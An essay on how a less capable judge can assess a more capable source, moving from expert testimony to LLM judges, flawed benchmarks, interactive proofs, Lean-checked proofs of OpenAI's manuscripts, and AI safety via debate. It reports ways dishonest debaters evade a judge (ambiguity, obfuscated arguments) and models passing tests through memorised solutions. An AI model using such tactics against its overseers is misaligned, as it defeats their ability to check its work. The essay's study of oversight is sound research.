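In Goldman's view, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she was more likely to agree with the first expert's claim if it was true than if it was false. She might have run her own experiment, or checked the first expert's reasons for errors. Goldman concluded that a novice shouldn't simply side with the larger group, since a few independent experts may provide better evidence than many people who follow someone else's opinion.

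Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argued that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. He thought the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he found the examples of gurus and rumours unconvincing. He also offered a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

A copied opinion can still count. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines someone cheating in a logic exam who sees that Beth and Chad have given one answer and Anna another. Chad copied Beth, but the philosopher Jennifer Lackey pointed out that he may have had a reason to copy her rather than Anna, so the two answers may not be evenly supported.

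Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheat thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good student, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her answer to a yes-or-no question then has a 70% chance of being right. Chad knows his classmates better, and would copy a good student 90% of the time and a guesser only 10%. His paper is worth looking at even though he has done no logic, because seeing that he copied Beth raises the chance that she is good from 50% to 90%, and the chance that her answer is right from 70% to 86%.

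The likelihood ratio still gives the right result here. Beth is more likely to be good if her answer is right, and Chad is more likely to copy her if she is good, so he is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. Copying does not always make the ratio 1, but it does when the novice already knows how reliable Beth is, or knows that Chad would have copied anybody.

Barnett proposes that a second opinion adds nothing when someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. This applies even when nobody copies anyone else. He imagines a woman, Dawn, who can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of people who go by its strut. Each method is 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either one. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because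 the millions all use one method and so count as a single opinion. *Value of independence between experts* similarly argues that groups that combine a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis.

### AI models that mark other models

AI developers often use one model to mark the answers of another, so researchers have been able to measure how a judge performs on questions it can't answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave six models 200 questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. Analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers against correct solutions, and five of the models then marked the same answers.

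GPT-4o's agreement score with the human markers was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on questions it couldn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 0.62 and 0.21. Yi 1.5 34B was an exception, at 0.23 and 0.26, but it was a poor judge throughout. GPT-4o could answer most of the questions, so its overall score of 0.48 didn't reflect this weakness. Someone who chose it as a judge based on that average would have been misled about the questions on which a better model might have an advantage.

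Krumdick and colleagues found that writing its own key first hardly helped GPT-4o mark answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Its score on those questions rose only to 0.24, compared with 0.67 when it was given a correct answer written by a person. A small model with a good key could agree with people better than GPT-4o did with a key written by an AI.

A judge might still recognise a better answer that she couldn't have produced herself, as people do with crossword clues. Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, tested this in August with three small models that sorted emails into phishing, spam and harmless messages. Each model was shown its own answer beside that of a larger and more accurate model from the same family, and had to pick the better one without being told the correct answer.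 It did this twice, with the two answers in a different order each time.

The small models mostly failed to recognise the better answer. When a model made the same choice whichever order the answers appeared in, it preferred its own answer 78% of the time, with a range from 52% for Qwen 7B to 95% for GPT-4.1 nano. Luthra and colleagues call this a strong self-preference bias. A simpler possible explanation is that a model shown the same email again, with no new knowledge, will probably reach the same answer and pick the option that matches it.

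These models were small and already old by August 2026, and they had little to recognise because each answer was a single label. Some of the researchers also work for Sublime Security, an email-security company, and were recommending a different way to evaluate models. The result fits the earlier findings, but it doesn't show how a strong judge would do if the answers came with reasons or a critic pointed out their flaws.

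A judge can learn more by looking at how a source reaches its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) deals with tests that can no longer show which model is best because several models answer every question correctly. The researchers gave AI judges only correct solutions, with all the working, and had them compare new models' solutions with those of models from the previous six months, whose abilities were known. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well 16 new models would do on harder questions.

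The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one. The judges' advantage was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, but it didn't shrink as the new models moved further ahead of the best old ones. So a judge may be able to tell from how two sources handle an easy problem which one is better at hard ones.

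The method failed on models that worked in a new way. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, arrived around the beginning of 2025. When the researchers repeated the test for that period, the judges badly underrated these models at mathematics. The error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary ones. Hiding the chains of thought reduced the error for reasoning models only to 3.37. The judges' idea of good work came from the older models. A source that knew far more than any before it might well work in an unfamiliar way too, and a judge who relied on style could mistake that for incompetence.

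### A chess program marks the world champions

Weak judges sometimes succeed. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess program called Crafty to compare how fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, played in title matches. For each move, they subtracted Crafty's valuation of the champion's move from its valuation of the move it rated highest. José Raúl Capablanca ranked first because he had the smallest average difference.

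Critics objected that many of the champions were stronger players than Crafty. If a champion saw further than the program, Crafty would mark his best moves as mistakes. In 2008, Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez concluded that where two champions' scores differed significantly, a stronger program or a deeper search was unlikely to change their order.

The method can work because Crafty and the champions tend to make different kinds of mistakes. A tired person may overlook a simple threat that a program will catch at once, while a program of that period might misjudge a slow plan that a champion understood. There was no particular reason for Crafty's mistakes to favour one champion over another, so over many games they would mostly cancel out. Crafty also measured how bad a move was, which is more informative than just marking it right or wrong.

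The cancellation may not have been complete. Capablanca liked clear, simple positions, where everyone makes fewer mistakes, and Guid and Bratko had to try to adjust for this. Crafty's verdicts also couldn't show whether any of the champions was better than Crafty. Its own preferred move never loses anything by its own valuation, so it would have had a perfect score. A judge who marks others against her own answers may correctly rank people who are better than she is, but she needs other evidence to learn that they are better.

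### When the official key is wrong

Professional examiners publish keys that look much more reliable than one person's answers, but these contain errors too. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error, so a judge who trusted the key would have marked a model's correct answer wrong.

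If an answer key is right on 90% of questions, an omniscient source scores 90%. A source that scores 95% must have reproduced at least half of the key's mistakes. A higher score near the top of the scale can therefore mean that a source has more in common with whoever wrote the key.

This has happened to tests that AI developers relied on. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software and automatic tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These problems alone could have caused a perfect programmer to fail up to about a sixth of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembered the expected solution could pass a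 test that rejected other correct ones, so some passes may have reflected memory rather than skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. It takes hard questions to tell an excellent source from a good one, but few people can check the answers.

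OpenAI looked for errors where models kept failing, which is a sensible place to start. A judge can similarly look for errors in her own key by having an expert settle every question on which she and the source disagree. If she is right 80% of the time, the source is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 23 questions in every hundred. The expert will find that she was wrong on 19 of these and the source on four. Correcting her 19 mistakes makes her key 99% accurate.

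But this kind of audit can't find mistakes that the judge and the source share, just as OpenAI's couldn't be expected to find tests that accept wrong solutions. With nested errors, the judge disagrees with the same source on 15 questions in every hundred, and the expert tells her that she was wrong about all of them. The source is wrong on five of the 85 questions where they agree, but she would naturally conclude that it is never wrong. She could discover these mistakes by having the expert also check a random sample of their agreements. A sample of about 50 would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one.

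## Checking the answer instead of the source

For some questions the judge needs neither an expert nor an answer key, because she can check an answer she could never have found. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 with pencil and paper may try 22 primes that don't divide it before reaching one that does. If a source suggests 83 × 97, she can check it with a single multiplication. The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them grows enormously with the size of the number, and Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test relies on this. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the correct factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

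Multiplying two proposed factors gives the same result whoever proposed them, so you can detect a wrong pair even from a habitual liar. For the same reason, a correct pair reveals little about the source, which may have chosen the primes first and multiplied them to get the number.

### Proving that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A source can prove that two graphs are the same by writing out the renumbering, which the judge then checks line by line. Proving that they differ is harder, because two graphs with 1,000 points each have far too many possible renumberings to try, and no known kind of short written proof works for every pair.

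In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this that works like a blind tasting. Someone who can't tell two wines apart can still test a friend who claims she can, by pouring one in secret and asking which it is. With graphs, the judge does the following:

1. She tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. She renumbers its points at random, with every renumbering equally likely.
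3. She shows the source only the renumbered graph and asks which of the two it came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. If it is right, she repeats the test with a new coin toss and a new renumbering.

A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on exactly two lines, so counting can't tell them apart. The 720 ways to number six points produce 60 different graphs from the hexagon and 10 from the triangles. No graph is on both lists, so a source that can work out the lists will always answer correctly.

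But if the source is lying and both graphs are hexagons, each of the same 60 results is equally likely whichever graph the judge picked. The graph she shows the source therefore contains no information about the coin, so the source can only guess, even with unlimited computing power. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the graphs are the same, since the source may just be bad at telling them apart. The coin must also stay hidden, because a source that could see it would pass every round with two identical graphs. The proof holds against a source that can calculate anything, as long as it can't see the coin. A source that knows everything presumably could see it, so the test wouldn't expose that source if it were dishonest.

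### What the general theorems add

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. In 1990, Adi Shamir showed exactly which claims a source can prove in this way to a judge with limited time. His result, known as IP = PSPACE, is that interactive proofs (IP) can settle the same questions that a computer could answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (PSPACE). One such question is which player can force a win in the board game Hex on a very large board. A source could convince the judge that the first player can, even though the judge could never examine all the possible games.

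Shamir built on a method, by Carsten Lund and others, for checking a sum with too many terms to add up. A small sum shows how the method catches a lie. In the expression x + 2xy, let x and y each be 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4, but suppose the source claims the total is 5.

1. The judge asks for the sum over both values of y, with x left as a letter. The true answer is 4x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, which would give the lie away, so the source sends 3x + 1, whose values add up to 5.
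2. She picks a random number for x, say 7. The true sum is now 28, but the source has committed itself to 22.
3. She asks for the expression with x = 7 and y left as a letter. The true answer is 7 + 14y. To keep its total at 22, the source sends 7 + 8y.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 3, and works out the original expression herself. It comes to 49, but the source's version gives 31, so she rejects the claim.

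The lie goes undetected only if she happens to pick a number at which the false expression equals the true one. For 3x + 1 and 4x, the only such number is 1. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but she needs only 100 rounds. If she picks from a trillion numbers, and no variable appears with a power above ten, the chance that she misses a lie is at most about one in a billion. Shamir showed how to turn claims about games into this kind of arithmetic, including long chains like "White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move".

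The theorem assumes nothing about the source's honesty or power, but it does assume that the judge can calculate reliably and choose random numbers that the source can't predict. If the source had known she would pick 7 for x, it could have sent a false expression that adds up to 5 but still gives the true value, 28, at x = 7, and the judge would not have caught the lie. An honest source also needs enormous computing power to produce the proof.

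In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved a stranger result, MIP* = RE. The judge now questions two sources that share entangled particles but can't communicate during the exchange. Their measurements on these particles can agree more closely than any advance plan would allow, though the sources can't use them to send messages. If a computer program eventually halts, two such sources can convince the judge that it does. If it runs forever, no strategy passes the test more than half the time, so twenty repetitions again reduce the chance of error to about one in a million.

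The obvious way to prove that a program halts is to run it, but that might take longer than the age of the universe. In this protocol, the judge's work depends only on the program's length. Entanglement gives the sources new ways to cheat, but it also lets the judge check that they are making the measurements she asked for. She can then give them work she couldn't do herself.

The judge has to keep the sources from communicating, for example by placing them far apart and demanding answers before light could travel between them. The sources may need an enormous amount of entanglement, so nobody will run this test on a difficult program. The test also works in only one direction, because no protocol of this kind lets the sources prove that a program runs forever in every case where it does.

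Debate, in which two sources argue for opposite answers, is another proof system for a limited judge. Both theorems above apply only to questions stated so exactly that a computer could in principle work on them, and hardly any of the questions people bring to an adviser are that exact.

### Catching contradictions

A judge can sometimes show that a source is wrong without knowing the right answer, by asking related questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried this on AI models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They chose tasks where people can't easily grade the answers, either because the AI is better at the task than people are or because nobody knows the truth yet.

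"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" found contradictions in every AI system it tested. A chess program far stronger than any human gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that record times in sports would rise and fall over the years, although a record for the fastest time can only fall. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when a felony was added to his criminal record.

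If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the judge can't tell which. A source that contradicts itself on 10 of 100 separate pairs of questions has given at least 10 wrong answers out of 200, an error rate of at least 5%. A single contradiction is enough to refute a claim to omniscience, and finding one is probably the easiest way to do it, because the judge doesn't need to know any of the correct answers.

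Consistency proves much less. A forecaster who gets the weather exactly backwards every day never contradicts herself. A source that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question also passes the simplest check, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Consistent answers are stronger evidence when it would have been harder to stay consistent while being wrong. A witness who improvises a false story may contradict himself under cross-examination, but someone who sincerely repeats a false encyclopedia won't. The judge can at least ask related questions of separate copies of an AI model that can't see each other's answers, much as Croesus questioned his oracles on the same day.

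### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a judge can go further and have a computer check every step. Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs written in an exact formal language. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) illustrates this with a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The person writing the proof types commands, such as one that combines the two given facts into a ≤ c. Lean turns the commands into a complete chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. The kernel doesn't receive the commands, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI typed them.

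A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that this depends on the kernel, the definitions and the results that the proof imports. The proof must also not use "sorry", a command that makes Lean accept a step without proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but a second kernel written by someone else is unlikely to have the same bug.

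Within those limits, this is about as strong as evidence gets, and the judge doesn't have to trust the source or understand the proof. She had several hundred chances to use this evidence in October 2026.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI used the code-sharing site GitHub to publish 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the larger claims, including a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

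About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The repository contains 524 Lean projects, but some don't cover their family's main claim. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) goes through 38 of the families. It labels 19 as having their headline result formalized, including the one with the zeta function result, and five more as having only companion results formalized. The labels come from reading the files rather than compiling them.

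Compiling takes little computing power. Aryal picked 96 of the projects at random and compiled them on a MacBook Air. They contained about 36,000 theorems, which is more mathematics than any human referee could read in a lifetime.

Human readers have to check the rest of the collection, and problems turned up within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*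 (2026) credits outside experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the majority that lack Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems right, because readers would then have come to the others knowing what they still had to check.

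*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes running an AI checker called OSVerify on another group of OpenAI papers, eleven preprints that each claimed progress on a central problem. The checker found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The report comes from people who use the checker and have reason to present it favorably. Still, if the report is accurate, the conclusions in these papers are a good deal more reliable than the arguments given for them.

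Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems, found the paper unintelligible, and would have thrown it away as a journal editor. A machine-checked proof gives such a reader reason to believe the theorem, but may not help him understand why it is true.

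### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator leaves out the word "prime", the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of it even if the file is named "Goldbach".

Real cases are subtler, like the one *LeanReviewBench* (2026) found in OpenAI's collection. The manuscript HyperbolicObstruction requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but its Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. How much such an omission matters depends on the claim, because dropping a condition makes a theorem stronger if it covers all objects of some kind, but weaker if it states only that such an object exists.

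Careful people make these mistakes too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 published theorems by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. The audit also found that in another seven papers, the published theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing, usually a trivial one. AI translators aren't obviously worse. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 473 of 494 machine-translated items faithful to the original papers. All the projects compiled, including those with the 21 unfaithful items.

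Reading the statements takes much less time than reading the proofs, but it needs rarer skills. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI had published in August. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements relied on 218 local definitions instead of the ones in Lean's main library, which many mathematicians have already examined. A reader has to compare each local definition with its standard meaning.

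One of the ten results is a claimed refutation of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Its formal statement is only 223 lines long. A day after publication, a critic claimed that the construction failed a condition of the conjecture, and a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this. Other people found an apparent error in the critique, which itself seemed to be machine-written. Four weeks later, as far as Kallel and El Louadi could find, no qualified specialist had publicly read the statement and explained what it meant. In its own files, OpenAI described the results as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them.

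Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this job, even in principle. To prove formally that a statement matches an informal question, somebody must first write the question formally, and then the same doubt arises about that version. This argument rules out a formal proof of faithfulness, but machines can still help, and the audit of the *Annals* theorems suggests they can help a lot. An AI that reads both versions is another fallible reader, but a mathematician can check its objections. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) suggests the useful precaution of writing down the claim in its author's own words before the translation begins, so that nobody can quietly adjust it to fit what Lean will accept.

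The written argument can also differ from the one that was checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean version and finds that they differ. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five because it uses a different method. Lean therefore did not check the lemma stated in the written proof.

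Bastounis and colleagues also show how a translation can hide an error. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, and the result compiled. Someone who checked only that the Lean version compiled would have concluded that the original proof was sound.

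Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A correct Lean proof helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that somebody has checked the formal statement, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper.

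This checking is possible only when the proof is available. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof comes out, everyone else has to judge the claim by OpenAI's record, with all the limits of such records.

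### Is checking easier than finding?

Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in 2022 that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this a very general principle and applies it to his field. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People will struggle to find all the bugs in the code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, it is much easier to decide whether it is one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

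In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. He thinks people get the impression that it is from a class of problems called NP, but those are, roughly, defined as the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts. Anybody can write one, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

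This is less of a problem for a judge who can refuse work. If she can't tell whether a program halts, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one or a proof. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but the source can also supply the factors. Much of the disagreement is about whether the source has to supply evidence with its answer.

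But refusing work only helps if the judge notices that something might be wrong. Wei's website could work perfectly for its users and still have a security hole they would never see. A source can show that code has a hole by pointing to one, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack, however many holes have already been fixed. Experience can mislead people because they remember the faults they caught and never hear about many of those they missed.

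*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example. An AI model drafted a proof of a conjecture, another reviewed it, and OSVerify then caught a major error. After a repair, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. Presumably the mathematicians could easily see the error once it was pointed out, as Leike would expect, but the three clean reviews were very weak evidence that the proof was correct. OpenAI similarly conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review.

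Leike seems to be right that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, but Wentworth also seems to be right that this doesn't make it easy to know that no flaws remain. Lean solves this problem for mathematics by checking every step of a proof, which catches any invalid step. A similar check that software is secure would need an exact definition of "secure", and writing that definition may be as hard as writing the software.

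### Questions with no such check

Some questions have no exact statement to check an answer against. A source may give excellent-sounding reasons for a moral or artistic judgement, but no procedure confirms the judgement the way multiplication confirms a pair of factors. The same is true of much advice. A plan may depend on hundreds of guesses about how people will react, and its author can't rule out a disastrous side effect that everybody has overlooked. The *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* discusses how some parts of AI safety research are easier to evaluate than others, which casts doubt on Leike's hope that his principle applies to the whole field.

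Nobody can check a forecast until the event, and claims about what would have happened otherwise may never be checkable. Many plain facts about the past can't be checked either. Herodotus couldn't find out what reply Croesus's messengers received at the shrine of Amphiaraus. A source that knew everything could repeat that reply word for word, but unless another record turns up, nobody could distinguish it from a good invention.

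## Setting one source against another

A patient who can't assess a diagnosis may still learn something from a second doctor who disputes it. She knows where the diagnosis is weakest, and if she wants him as a patient, she has a reason to tell him. She might point out that a common painkiller can cause the same symptoms, and he needs no medical knowledge to say whether he takes it.

A rival can therefore find flaws for the judge, who then only has to confirm them. Leike's principle was that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. The method fails if the rival can't find the flaw either, or if he can convince the judge that a sound step is flawed.

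### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game for training AI models that know more than their supervisors. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, which is the model that said the most useful true things. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

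Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up. The judge hasn't heard most of the arguments about either place. But Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had known one, so the one exchange the judge heard is evidence about all the other arguments.

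The game depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with a photograph that two debaters could see and the judge couldn't. In their example, Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has to claim it's a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green above and below that spot. Bob now needs a new lie for each detail around the first one. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

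The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used programs and pictures of handwritten digits. The program acting as judge saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to name a false digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the debate, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them, whereas most people who argue can misreport the evidence.

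In theory, debate can go much further. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when the true figure is 78,498. Bob asks her how many are in each half. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so if her answers add up to her total, at least one must be false. Bob picks a false one, and she has to divide that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

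Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides, debates can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. The judge in a debate doesn't need the unpredictable random numbers that Shamir's proofs require, because the rival chooses which part of the argument to examine.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. Bob must always know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, so he must be able to count the primes himself. He must also be about as capable as she is, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same model, which would give even an AI model that claimed to know everything an equally capable rival. But two copies are likely to share many mistakes, and neither copy will challenge those.

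### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people played the game, dishonest debaters were evasive, or said something ambiguous and chose its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano found ways to deal with many of these tricks. Against ambiguity, for example, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and because the copy was saved before the later arguments, it can't adjust its answer to suit them.

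They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer can quickly show isn't prime, although factoring it is infeasible. A dishonest debater claims it has no factors below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false but can't say which. If she could keep picking the false one, she would soon have a factor.

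She can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a liar can say the same about a sound proof. In this example she might still win by explaining that factors are hard to find, so her failure to find one proves nothing. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this would work in general. For every physics question they had been studying, they could construct a false argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

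In their method, the debater looks for a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He asserts the claim, uses it to support his answer, and repeats the process. Before long, he has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

If one step in a thousand-step argument is false, a judge who checks 50 steps at random will miss it 95% of the time. Honest arguments of this length are also hard to defend. In the ones Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step for the honest side to win. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable, and concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to hold despite a few.

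### Rewarding well-placed doubt

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates of this kind that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters then lose the advantage of following only one line of the argument.

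*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut but changes the rival's job. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a step where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward grows with the size of his error.

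Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true but is certain that the conclusion is false. Alice will probably pick a true step, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, keep any dishonest Alice from beating him, using about as much computation as she does.

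The cost falls on honest provers. An honest Alice with a correct 100-step proof is in trouble too, because Bob can give each step 99% and still doubt the conclusion. She can win only if her argument is what the paper calls stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability of

ρ × ε

of being wrong, however the errors are spread across the steps. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being false, the proof could be certain to contain a false one, as in the example above.

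Suppose instead that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims only that most of them do. Her claim would be wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were flawed, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, her claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

If every argument that Alice can find is fragile, this method rejects her conclusion even when it is true. That is the right kind of error for a judge who would rather miss a truth than believe a falsehood. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical steps in Lean and keep this kind of debate for less formal evidence. Their guarantee also holds only on average, so although the rewards push the models towards correct answers, the judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

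The paper had a flaw of the kind it studies. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers, now coauthors, found and corrected the mistake. The acknowledgements also credit Lean, a proof assistant, with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The first experiments with language models gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests part of the advantage came from debaters quoting the text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues let weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains.

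Both groups compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Some experiments made the adviser defend an assigned answer even when it was wrong, which understated how well consultancy can work.

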